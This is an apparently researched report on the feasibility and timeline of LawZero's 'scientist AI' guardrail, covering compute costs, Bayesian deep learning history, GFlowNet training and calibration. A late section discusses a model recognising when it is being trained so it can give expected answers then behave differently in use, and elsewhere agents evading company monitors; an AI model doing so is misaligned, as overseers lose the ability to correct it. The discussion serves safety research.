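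These figures assume that scientist AI needs as much compute as an ordinary model to reach the same ability. If it needed five times as much, the lag would grow by one year. Bengio expects it to need less, because he thinks a model that learns causes will cope better with unfamiliar situations, but LawZero has not yet shown this in a trained system.

Contextualization requires further computation. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it. If a model as large as the new predictor read every document and rewrote it at the same length, this would add about two-thirds to the computation needed for training. A model one-tenth the size would add only about 7%, but might distinguish facts from claims less accurately. LawZero could reuse the rewritten data for later models, so it would not have to repeat all the rewriting each time.

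Reductions in the compute needed for training help most when the target stays fixed. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to one-third each year. A developer with a tenth of the compute it needs today would have enough in 2.1 years without buying more, or in just over one year if its own compute also tripled each year. It could match the abilities of today's agents this way. But the leading companies benefit from better methods too, so these methods alone do not help anyone catch up with their newest models.

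Scientist AI may also miss out on some of the savings, because companies keep many of their methods secret and consequence invariance rules out using much of their recent work on reinforcement learning. LawZero can still use records of what agents did and what happened next as ordinary training data, so Bengio believes a predictor could learn practical skills from the companies' experiments without being trained by their method.

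### Estimated dates for each stage

The dates below are estimates of when a system would first work, excluding any delay in adoption. They all assume that the method works and that AI tools speed up LawZero's engineering no more than they do now.

| Stage | Estimated date | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale demonstration | Mid-2027 to end of 2028 | LawZero trains a rough model by about April 2027, then needs between a few months and 20 months to get convincing results |
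| Usable guardrail adapted from an existing model | Late 2027 to end of 2029 | Fine-tuning improves honesty without making the model too slow or too weak to screen agents |
| Usable guardrail trained from scratch | Mid-2028 to end of 2030 | A specialised model is enough, and takes one to two years after the small demonstration |
| Predictor at frontier scale | 2029 to 2032 | A company or government provides billions of dollars after a successful demonstration |
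| Safe agent built from the predictor | 2030 to 2035 | Developers need one to three more years to train the agent and make a safety case for it |

The range for the frontier-scale predictor comes from adding up the steps. If the small demonstration succeeds in mid-2027, fundraising takes six months, and preparing and training the large model takes a year, the predictor arrives around the start of 2029. If the demonstration takes until the end of 2028 and the other two steps take two years each, it arrives at the end of 2032. The faster schedule leaves almost no time to recover from a failed training run. A leading company that adopted the method early could skip much of the fundraising, but would still have to rewrite the data and train the model.

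The early dates are less likely than the late ones. LawZero has never published a contextualizer, and making a new training method reliable takes much longer than getting it to work once. A guardrail must also be fast. If it runs the explainer to generate several hypotheses before every action, it may slow an agent so much that companies use it only for the riskiest actions.

An adapted guardrail would probably not be ready in time for the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown. It could be ready by March 2028, OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, but only if LawZero keeps close to its fastest schedule. If the safe agent arrives in the first half of its estimated range, it would be ready before October 2032, when Metaculus users expect the first general AI system.

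### The objection that it will come too late

Bengio says LawZero only has to produce evidence good enough to persuade someone with far more compute to use its method. This is his answer to critics who say that leading models cost too much to match. If a leading company adopted the method, the compute gap would disappear, but making the method reliable would still take work.

Wiblin doubted that companies would be so slow to invest if scientist AI were really more capable. Bengio replied that companies did not yet understand the idea, because he had not published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. The mathematics has since appeared in the July paper. Wiblin also suggested that a company falling behind might take the risk in the hope of overtaking its rivals. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a company likely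 to do so.

Bengio concedes that scientist AI might come too late. He argues that LawZero should try anyway, because even a 1% chance that everyone dies is unacceptable and he sees no better path. This is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't make scientist AI any more likely to arrive in time. The guardrail is a stronger reply, because it could reduce some of the risk years before the full design is ready.

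Wiblin also objected that improving current safety methods might do more good than developing scientist AI. If today's practices carry a 50% risk of disaster and fixing their worst faults would cut that to 10%, a perfect alternative could then remove only the remaining 10 percentage points. Bengio answered that the world can pursue both, and that developing scientist AI would cost a fraction of what the companies already spend.

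How much scientist AI would add depends on how well the fixes work. Suppose it has a one-in-five chance of arriving in time and would then remove all the remaining risk. If the fixes leave a 10% risk, scientist AI reduces the expected risk by 2 percentage points. If they leave 40%, because capable agents learn to evade the companies' monitors as Bengio fears, it reduces the expected risk by 8 points. Even a 2-point reduction would easily justify a few hundred million dollars. Whether it would justify the researchers' time is less clear, because they could instead be improving the monitors that companies will rely on in 2027.

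## Why Bayesian deep learning fell behind

Researchers have tried to make neural networks Bayesian since the early 1990s. Their methods fell behind ordinary training because they needed much more computation and usually improved predictions only a little. Scientist AI also depends on approximating a Bayesian posterior, so this record is a reason to doubt that it will mature quickly. Scientist AI averages over hypotheses about the world instead of over network weights, which removes some of those obstacles, but its developers haven't yet shown that this works at the scale of a leading language model.

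### Averaging over every possible network

Ordinary training searches for one setting of a network's weights that fits the data well. Many other settings usually fit about equally well and disagree about unfamiliar cases. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all of them, just as scientist AI would average over theories:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is a question, y a possible answer, D the training data and w one setting of all the network's weights. The first term inside the integral is the probability a network with those weights assigns to the answer. The second is the posterior probability of the weights, which determines how much that network contributes to the integral.

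Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 25.6 million weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, the number of possible settings would have 7.7 million digits. Almost all of those settings predict badly, and the good ones lie in regions with complicated shapes, so picking settings at random would almost never find one.

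### Four ways to approximate the average

Markov chain sampling moves step by step through the space of weights and, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The researcher then averages the predictions of the networks it visited. The most accurate version, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, simulates a particle sliding over a surface shaped by the posterior probability. It would give exact samples if it could run forever, but every small step requires a pass through the whole dataset. Faster versions use a small batch of data at each step, which biases the result.

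Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, usually a separate bell curve for each weight, and adjusts each curve's centre and width to fit the posterior as closely as possible. This doubles the number of quantities to learn and adds noise to training. The bell curves also cover only one region of good settings, and they miss cases where one weight can safely rise only if another falls.

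The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained in the ordinary way and measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from their trained values. If a weight can change a lot without worsening the fit, many values of it are plausible. The full approximation needs a number for every pair of weights, about 330 trillion for ResNet-50, so researchers often apply the method only to the network's last layer. The approximation also describes only the region around the trained weights.

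A deep ensemble is the simplest option. Developers train the same network several times from different random starting points and average the answers. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one. Nothing ensures that the five represent the posterior in the right proportions, but they often land in different regions, which a single bell curve cannot cover.

### The cold-posterior effect

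In 2020 the field faced a more basic problem than cost. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that the Bayesian average could predict worse than one ordinary network. They sampled the posteriors of two small networks. One classified the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes and 50,000 training images, and the other judged whether film reviews were positive. They then sharpened each posterior with a "temperature" T:

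p_T(w | D) ∝ p(w | D)^(1/T)

At T = 1, the tempered posterior is the true posterior. Suppose the weights have only two possible settings, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. At T = 0.1, raising both probabilities to the tenth power and rescaling gives 0.983 and 0.017. This is like counting every piece of evidence ten times, so it should make predictions overconfident, but the image classifier improved at temperatures below about 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, it beat both the true posterior and a single ordinary network.

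To find the cause, Wenzel and colleagues compared their sampler with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on tiny networks and artificial data. The two agreed closely, so poor sampling was an unlikely explanation. The prior seemed a more likely one. They had used a common prior, a bell curve for each weight, and networks drawn at random from it tended to put nearly every photograph into the same few classes. But changing the width of the bell curve did not remove the effect, and in a separate test larger networks showed it more strongly. They questioned whether a better approximation would help if the true posterior was itself poor.

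### A near-exact test

A year later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, approached the question by brute force. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's TPU chips, using a 20-layer image classifier and about 41,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Each of three chains produced 290 samples, of which they discarded the first 50. Each sample took 70,248 steps, so the whole run made

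3 × 290 × 70,248 ≈ 61 million passes through the data

Wenzel and colleagues trained their ordinary classifier with 200 passes. The near-exact average therefore took as many passes as 300,000 ordinary training runs.

The table compares near-exact sampling with methods that need less compute. "Agreement" is the share of test images on which a method chooses the same class as the near-exact average. For near-exact sampling itself, agreement compares one chain with the other two.

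| Method | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact sampling | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% |
| Sampling with small batches (best version) | 89.6% | 76.4% | 92.7% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |

On normal images the true posterior did very well without sharpening. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the cold-posterior effect to data augmentation, the common practice of training on flipped and shifted copies of each image. When they turned augmentation off in the code from the 2020 study, the effect disappeared. The copies add evidence that the Bayesian formula doesn't count, and sharpening may partly correct for this.

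Other researchers found that augmentation was only one of several causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation, augmentation or the prior alone. Curation means keeping only the clearest examples, so that each label is stronger evidence than the formula assumes. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), the effect always implies underfitting, meaning that the model hasn't learned as much from its data as it could. If sharpening helps, a developer therefore knows that something is wrong, but still has to work out whether the cause is the data, the prior or the approximation.

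The comparison also shows why few developers felt they were missing much. With augmentation, Wenzel and colleagues' ordinary classifier reached 92.2% accuracy, higher than the near-exact average reached without it. The comparison is rough because the two studies used slightly different networks and amounts of data. But flipping and shifting photographs takes almost no computation, and seems to have helped at least as much as 61 million passes through the data.

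The results on corrupted images are more worrying for scientist AI. When Izmailov and colleagues added noise, blur and other damage to the test images, the near-exact average did no better than one ordinary network and six points worse than the ensemble. Part of the reason may be that the sampling had not finished. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the same samples and found that the accuracy of the three chains differed by up to 8% on some kinds of damage. If the chains had all explored the full posterior, they should have agreed more closely. The posterior itself may also handle unfamiliar inputs badly. That would be a problem because a guardrail will often have to judge actions unlike any in its training data, and the safety argument for scientist AI assumes that the exact posterior behind the guardrail is safe.

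### Variational training at the scale of GPT-2

One method has since sharply reduced the computation that variational training needs. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim et al., 2024) introduced IVON, a variational training method, and used it to train language models from scratch. No earlier variational method could do this accurately with about as much computation as Adam, the standard training method. IVON needs little extra computation because it reuses information from each training step to estimate how far each weight could move without making the model worse.

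The researchers trained models with the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on 49 billion tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. For the largest model, with 773 million weights, perplexity was 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, a widely used version of Adam. With AdamW, increasing the model's size from 355 million to 773 million weights lowered perplexity from 14.5 to 13.0, nearly four times the gain from switching to IVON.

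IVON made more difference to calibration. When Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 6.6 percentage points with AdamW, 3.8 with the older method SGD and 2.2 with IVON. But the IVON figure came from averaging the answers of 64 sampled networks. When they used only the centre of each bell curve, which takes no more computation than running an ordinary network, the gap was 3.5 points, hardly better than with SGD. Most of the improvement over SGD therefore requires extra computation every time someone uses the model, and a guardrail that screens an agent's actions would need it for every action.

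The same study tested the older approximations on CIFAR-10. One ordinary network trained with SGD classified 91.9% of the images correctly, the Laplace approximation 91.5%, IVON 92.7% and an ensemble of five ordinary networks 93.6%. Five IVON models together reached 94.4% but were less well calibrated than a single IVON model.

These experiments showed that variational training can work for large networks, at least for models the size of GPT-2. They did not test the models that companies sell today. Even a small LawZero model, with 8 billion weights and 2 trillion training tokens, would take about 400 times as much computation to train as the largest GPT-2 model in the study.

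### Why developers stayed with ordinary training

As of early 2020, Wenzel and colleagues knew of no publicized use of Bayesian neural networks in industry. An obvious reason was the amount of computation they required, which *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) still described as a common obstacle, along with the need for better approximations. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a doctoral thesis, noted that Bayesian inference, unlike ordinary training, does not work well with large networks and datasets.

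The thesis also explains why priors remained unclear. A doctor can say before a trial that a drug is unlikely to cure everyone, but nobody can say what value a network's ten-millionth weight should have, because people can't interpret a single weight. Izmailov and colleagues found this less damaging than it sounds, since several priors gave similar results and the network's design seemed to matter more.

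Software probably widened the gap. The 2014 survey *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* noted that tools for Bayesian inference supported deep networks poorly, while user-friendly packages such as Caffe and Theano were helping ordinary deep learning spread through industry. Wider use then gave programmers more reason to improve the ordinary tools. This matters less now, because a developer can replace Adam with IVON by adding about two lines of code.

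The small gains seem to be the most important cause, because faster computers and better software don't make them larger. A company that can double its training budget will usually improve its product more by training a larger model than by approximating the posterior better. If it needs better estimates of uncertainty, it can train a few copies of the same network and average their predictions. These deep ensembles were hard to beat because they required no new theory and came closer to the near-exact average than standard variational inference did.

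Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that this judges Bayesian methods by the wrong standard. The 25 authors include members of all three teams whose experiments appear above. Deep-learning research concentrates on accuracy with large collections of images and text, and they argue that this focus overlooks areas where Bayesian methods have more to offer, such as measuring uncertainty, choosing which data to collect next, learning continually and working with scientific data. They acknowledge that challenges remain, and suggest combining Bayesian methods with large existing models instead of competing with them.

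Their argument fits scientist AI well, since a guardrail needs good probabilities more than fluent text. It also helps explain the lag, because companies were paying for accuracy and fluency. But better probabilities would still be expensive to produce even if there were demand for them, and the results on corrupted images show that a closer approximation is not always safer.

### One network that proposes many hypotheses

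In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues point out that most earlier Bayesian work tried to represent a distribution over the weights of a neural network. For Scientist AI, they propose a single network, with one setting of its weights, that generates many different explanations of the data. The uncertainty is then about statements such as "this compound lowers blood pressure". In the July 2026 version, the predictor approximates a posterior over which statements are true together.

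This makes the prior easier to choose, because it can favour short explanations, which people can read and judge. The choice of language still matters, since a theory that is short in one language may be long in another, and the 2025 paper leaves that choice open. The change also lets developers use ordinary hardware and software, because they are training one network.

But a single network's probabilities can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues call this "computational uncertainty", since more computation would reduce it, and suggest putting a confidence interval around each answer. If the predictor gives an action a 5% chance of causing harm, with an interval from 1% to 15%, a cautious guardrail would use the 15% figure. One simple way to get such an interval is to train several predictors, known as a deep ensemble, and measure how much their answers differ, but this would again multiply the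 compute needed.

### How a GFlowNet learns to sample

The network must learn to propose each hypothesis with a frequency that matches its posterior probability. One method is a GFlowNet, or generative flow network, which builds an object in steps and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given score. Ordinary reinforcement learning would look for the highest-scoring object and might ignore the others. For scientist AI, the score would be the prior probability of a hypothesis times the probability of the data given that hypothesis.

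Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, developed a widely useful training rule for these networks. (Yoshua Bengio is one of the five authors.) For every path that leads to a finished object x, the rule requires

Z × (product of forward probabilities) = R(x) × (product of backward probabilities)

R(x) is the object's score, and Z is the network's estimate of the total score of all objects. The forward probabilities are the probabilities of each choice made while building the object. The backward probabilities divide the object's score among the paths that lead to it, and are needed when there is more than one.

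Suppose the plants in a greenhouse have died, and the possible causes are frost, pests or both. Given the evidence, frost alone has a score of 7, pests alone 1 and both together 2. The scores total 10, so the right probabilities are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The network starts with an empty explanation, adds one cause, then either stops or adds the other. It can reach "both" in two orders, so each order gets a backward probability of 0.5.

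A correctly trained network picks frost first with probability 0.8 and then stops with probability 0.875. It picks pests first with probability 0.2 and then stops with probability 0.5. All four paths satisfy the rule:

| Path | Z × forward probabilities | Score × backward probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Frost, stop | 10 × 0.8 × 0.875 = 7 | 7 × 1 = 7 |
| Pests, stop | 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
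| Frost, pests, stop | 10 × 0.8 × 0.125 = 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |
| Pests, frost, stop | 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 |

Training starts with wrong probabilities and corrects them one path at a time. The error on a path is the squared logarithm of the left side divided by the right:

error = [log(left side / right side)]²

If the network starts with Z at 10 and gives every choice a probability of 0.5, the left side for "frost, stop" is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. The right side is 7, so the error is about 1.06, and the next adjustment makes that path more likely. For "pests, stop", the left side is again 2.5 but the right side is 1, so training makes that path less likely. Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the error is zero on every path, the network samples each object in exact proportion to its score. The network never has to list all the objects because it learns Z during training.

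### Missed hypotheses and other troubles

The guarantee holds only if the error is zero on every path. Suppose the greenhouse network tries frost alone early in training and stops trying anything else. It can set Z to 7 and give "frost, stop" a probability of 1. The left side is then 7 × 1 = 7, which equals the right side, so the error is zero on the only path the network visits. The network therefore assigns a probability of 1 to frost alone being the cause, when the right probability is 0.7, and the mistake doesn't show up in its training error.

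Bengio and colleagues call this the exploration challenge. Developers can reduce it by making the network choose more randomly during training, but the network will still visit only a tiny fraction of the vast number of possible hypotheses. They also suggest giving scientist AI every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least considers those. This wouldn't help with a danger that nobody has thought of, and a confidence interval based on the hypotheses the network did find may not account for that danger either.

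Long hypotheses bring a second difficulty, credit assignment, which is working out which choices led to a good result. Earlier GFlowNet training rules compared neighbouring steps, so they needed many updates to carry information about the final score back to the first choices (*GFlowNet Foundations*, 2021). Trajectory balance speeds this up by using the whole path at once, and Whitammer and colleagues used it to train networks to produce much longer sequences. But if the total for a path of 1,000 choices is wrong, a single error figure doesn't show which choices caused the error. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) addresses a related problem, that training may give too little credit to an important part shared by many good objects. It proposes a modified rule that gives more credit to the shared part.

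The score may be the hardest part to scale. In the greenhouse example the scores were given, but scientist AI would have to calculate how well each hypothesis explains a huge body of data. That calculation is intractable because a hypothesis usually leaves many details open, and the system would have to add up all the possibilities. Bengio and colleagues suggest letting the predictor estimate the score, which means the predictor's mistakes would affect what the explainer learns. They expect this to penalize theories whose consequences are hard to compute. Quantum physics, their example, is accurate in principle but may lose to simpler chemical theories for large molecules because nobody can do the full calculation. For molecules this is often a sensible compromise, but a correct theory of how an agent might cause harm could lose weight for the same reason.

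LawZero could still choose another approximation, but any alternative would also need to find good hypotheses and score them at an acceptable cost.

### What the lag suggests about timing

In 2025, four years after the first GFlowNet papers, Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried these methods only on short theories about particular fields, which a network much smaller than a leading AI model could write. Researchers have used GFlowNets to propose molecules and small causal models, and to fine-tune language models, but a hypothesis about what an agent's plan would do to a hospital network is far more complex than a molecule. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledged that systems that must learn their own model of the world have generally done less well than systems given one, such as the rules of Go.

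Unclear priors and poor software held back distributions over weights, but scientist AI largely avoids both problems. Bengio and colleagues also argue that only computation limits their method, because the system can generate its own examples and keep improving without new real-world data. But the small gains that kept companies away from Bayesian deep learning could easily recur. Developers will ask whether scientist AI gives better probabilities than an ordinary model, or an ensemble of them, that costs the same to train and run, and no published experiment yet shows whether it does.

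The history also suggests a delay of roughly five years. Variational training matched ordinary training at the scale of GPT-2 in 2024, five years after OpenAI released GPT-2 and thirteen years after an early practical variational method for neural networks. With the same five-year lag, scientist AI would match the leading models of 2026 in 2031. That falls within the estimated range of 2029 to 2032 for a predictor at frontier scale, but ordinary models would have had five more years to improve.

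Bayesian deep learning is only one case, so it is weak evidence, and its researchers had far less money than a leading company. A determined company could probably shorten the delay by running many large experiments at once. Without such a company, this history makes the late end of the range, or a date after it, more likely than the early end. The history is less relevant to a guardrail adapted from an existing language model, because that version can be useful long before anyone can approximate the full posterior well.

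## Starting from pretrained language models

A pretrained language model already has much of what scientist AI needs, so fine-tuning one is the quickest way to build a predictor. Compared with training from scratch, fine-tuning might save six months to a year for a guardrail and one to three and a half years for a predictor at frontier scale. But a pretrained model has learned to imitate people, and the July 2026 safety argument does not cover a predictor built from one.

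### From text to probabilities

Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge, a command of language and the ability to write plausible hypotheses. According to Wiblin's summary of their April interview, Bengio thinks scientist AI can reuse almost all the data and techniques behind today's models. The main changes are to the training objective and the format of the data.

A pretrained language model does not separately estimate whether a claim is true. If it continues a post from a Flat Earth forum, it should predict more Flat Earth claims, because that is what people write there. To turn the model into an approximate predictor, a developer first trains it on contextualized data, which distinguish claims from facts.

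The developer also needs a probability for each statement. A language model already gives one for every possible next token. If the model is asked whether a statement is true and gives "true" a probability of 0.30 and "false" 0.10, the developer can take the probability that the statement is true to be 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. At first that number mostly reflects what a person would answer, so the developer has to train the model further until the number reflects the evidence.

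A pretrained model can already write hypotheses for the predictor to evaluate, but it tends to produce the ones people mention often. Further training has to make it sample hypotheses in proportion to their probability instead.

The training objective must also penalize inconsistent probabilities. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow, 0.5 to a flood if it rains, and 0.4 to both rain and a flood. The last figure should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. One possible penalty is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the assigned and correct figures, [ln(0.4 / 0.3)]² ≈ 0.08, which falls to zero when they are equal. Bengio and colleagues expect such penalties to expose arguments that sound plausible but do not support their conclusions. A false theory can still be consistent, so the observations in the data have to rule it out.

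### Teaching a model to sample explanations

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, tested the sampling step on models with up to 6 billion weights. Bengio was one of the authors. They treated an explanation as a missing piece of text, Z, between a beginning X and an ending Y. If a cat is hungry at the start of a story and full at the end, a good middle says that it ate something. The probability of each middle is

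p(Z | X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y)

where the sum runs over every possible middle Z′. A language model can easily compute the top line for any one middle, but it cannot add up all of them. GFlowNet training needs only the top line, and Hu and colleagues took that score from the language model itself.

They first asked a model for random whole numbers up to 100, each equally likely. The original model strongly favoured some numbers. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, taught it to give valid numbers but left the bias in place, because every valid number earned the same reward. GFlowNet training removed almost all of the bias. The KL divergence, a measure of distance from the right distribution, fell from 3.37 to less than 0.0001.

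The harder tasks were filling in a missing sentence in a five-sentence story, judging whether a film review was subjective, and solving arithmetic problems with a simple calculator.

| Task | GFlowNet fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing sentence (similarity to the original) | 0.184 | 0.094 | – |
| Reviews, 10 labelled examples | 71.4% | 64.3% | – |
| Reviews, 20 labelled examples | 81.1% | 69.1% | – |
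| Reviews, 50 labelled examples | 87.7% | 89.7% | – |
| Arithmetic with 3 numbers | 95.2% | 72.1% | 30.6% |
| Arithmetic with 4 numbers | 75.4% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| Arithmetic with 5 numbers (none in training) | 40.7% | 12.8% | 5.6% |

For each review, the model wrote ten possible reasons and took a majority vote on the answers they led to. This helped most when there were few labelled examples, and with 50 it no longer beat ordinary fine-tuning. In arithmetic, training with PPO produced text that scored well but used the calculator incorrectly. A model that samples in proportion to the score is less likely to produce only outputs that exploit one such flaw in the scoring.

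Hu and colleagues note that the method improves inference but leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, so the model still makes false statements and is still poorly calibrated. The score also measures how likely a piece of text is, so the best "explanation" is whatever an author would probably have written. If most authors share a misconception, the sampler will reproduce it. Scientist AI would need the same sampling method with a score that depends on truth.

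Later researchers have extended the sampling to harder problems. *GFlowPO* (2026) lists applications to mathematics and puzzles and a faster way to train reasoning models, and *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) applies the idea to questions about images. In *GFlowRL* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues at Microsoft Research removed the extra network that estimates the total score of all possible answers, and added two corrections to keep training stable. They believe theirs is the first method of this kind to scale stably to large reasoning models of different designs. This makes the 2023 limit of 6 billion weights look much less serious. Scoring is still the harder problem, because a program can check a sum but not most claims about the world.

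### Training for honest probabilities

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the pretrained model was well calibrated and that later training made its calibration worse. This suggested that developers should take probabilities from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Newer work suggests that reinforcement learning's effect on calibration depends largely on the reward.

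*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) explains that training usually gives reasoning models a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the evidence gives answer A a 70% chance of being right and B 30%. Always choosing A gives the highest average reward, so training pushes the model's probability for A towards 1. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts overconfidence for this reason, based on theory rather than measurement.

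A proper scoring rule removes the incentive, because the best expected score comes from stating the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where lower is better. If the model states a probability p for A, its expected score is

0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p²

This is 0.30 when p = 1, 0.25 when p = 0.5, and lowest, at 0.21, when p = 0.7.

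*SanSi* (2026) builds this rule into reinforcement learning by subtracting the probability the model gave its chosen answer from the reward. If A is correct 70% of the time and B 30%, but the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, choosing A earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average and choosing B earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training moves probability from A to B until they reach 0.7 and 0.3, where both earn zero on average. Over three training runs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7.6 percentage points, compared with 9.3 for supervised training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 71.7% and 72.0% respectively. Three runs are too few to show which method is better, but they show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to ruin calibration.

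Language models that forecast real events give similar results. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained with several scoring rules. All the trained models had better Brier scores and calibration than the original model, but it is harder to say which rule works best because one of them produced about seven times as much text during training as another. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), describes a forecaster with 14 billion weights that matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated.

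The same survey reports an experiment in which a separate calibrator that adjusts a model's probabilities did better than fine-tuning the model for forecasting. It calls for a comparison with equal data and computing power. If the calibrator works just as well in that comparison, good calibration is weak evidence that the model itself has become more honest.

All these methods need questions with known answers, but a guardrail must also judge things nobody records, such as whether an agent is concealing a mistake. Scientist AI is supposed to learn about these from contextualized claims and the consistency penalty, neither of which the forecasting experiments tested. Consequence invariance permits training on a fixed set of past questions but not rewarding a live forecaster for outcomes it can influence.

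### Why the guarantee does not carry over

The July 2026 bound is reassuring only if R, the share of dangerous predictors before training, is small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small for a new network because its errors are unlikely to line up. A new network can also start with every estimate near 50%, so to approve a dangerous action when the limit is 1%, it would have to wrongly lower its estimate of harm from about 50% to below 1%.

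A pretrained model already assigns high confidence to some claims, including some that come from people who had reasons to play down a danger. Its errors may already be correlated. The inequality would still hold with this starting point, but the argument that R is small would not apply. Fine-tuning a pretrained model also violates the simpler condition that the predictor learn only from contextualized data.

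The fallback result, that enough training brings a predictor close to the Bayesian posterior, provides little assurance about fine-tuned models. It could in principle apply when training starts from a pretrained model, but people choose fine-tuning because it is short. A brief run may change how the model answers familiar questions while leaving its earlier behavior intact elsewhere.

A developer can avoid some of those habits by choosing a base model, a version released before reinforcement learning has trained it to produce answers people approve of. But it has still learned from text written by people who want to survive, persuade and win. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat fine-tuned versions of these models as evidence about the method, not as the final predictor.

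### Whether an inherited model could recognise training

An unwanted goal would be harder to remove if the model could tell when it was being trained. It could avoid correction by giving the expected answers during training, then behave differently in use. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, all at LawZero, looked for one way a model might detect training. They tested eight open-weight models with 8 to 36 billion weights.

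They disturbed the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads, using either dropout or Gaussian noise. Dropout sets a random share of those numbers to zero, and some developers use it only in training. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to each. In the first test, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked the model which one. Every model reached about 80% accuracy or better once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. To check that the models weren't simply biased toward choosing the disturbed sentence, the researchers asked ordinary questions about the same kinds of sentences, such as which one was about animals. Within a suitable range of strengths, the models still answered these correctly at least 95% of the time.

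Naming the disturbance was much harder. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, became steadily better at it as both kinds of disturbance grew stronger. Qwen3-32B was strongly biased toward answering "dropout", and correctly answered "noise" only 14.5% of the time even at the highest noise level. With the less familiar labels "masking" and "jitter", it correctly identified noise up to 86.7% of the time. Fifty pairs of unrelated labels produced no similar pattern, so the two models seem to connect the disturbance with the labels' meanings.

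In Olmo3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, the base model could already locate a disturbance more often than chance. Starting fine-tuning from a base model would therefore not remove the ability. A predictor trained from scratch might acquire it too, but the ability would be dangerous only in a model that also had a reason to behave differently.

Fornasiere and colleagues did not show that any model used these signals to recognise training or to deceive anyone. Their models' technical manuals do not mention either disturbance in training, and a developer can omit dropout. Other clues are harder to remove. Contextualized training records look quite different from the live plans that a guardrail has to judge, and the researchers cite a report by Anthropic that its recent models can distinguish training data from data in real use. A test of a fine-tuned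 predictor should therefore compare its honesty on queries that look like training with its honesty on queries that look like real use.

### What each route costs

Between fine-tuning and training from scratch lies continued pretraining, in which a developer takes an existing model and trains it on a large body of contextualized text. The estimates below assume 10 billion new tokens for fine-tuning, 1 trillion for continued pretraining and 15 trillion for training from scratch. They use the same training rule, chip speed and rent as the earlier estimate for LawZero's small models. For a model with 70 billion weights, training from scratch takes

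6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

or about 4.4 million chip-hours. The frontier figures start from the assumed US$3 billion for a full-scale model and fall in proportion to the number of tokens.

| | Fine-tuning | Continued pretraining | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost, 70 billion weights | US$9,000 | US$900,000 | US$13 million |
| Training time on 2,000 chips, same model | 90 minutes | 6 days | 3 months |
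| Computing cost, frontier scale | US$2 million | US$200 million | US$3 billion |
| Time saved, guardrail | 6–12 months | 3–9 months | None |
| Time saved, frontier scale | 1–3.5 years | 0.5–3 years | None |
| Does the July 2026 argument apply? | No | No | Yes, if its assumptions hold |

The costs leave out staff, failed runs and rewriting data, which could add up to two-thirds. Sampling many explanations for every question might make fine-tuning ten times as expensive. Fine-tuning at frontier scale would then cost US$20 million, which LawZero could have paid from its original funding. Continued pretraining would use nearly all the money Canada and Germany have promised.

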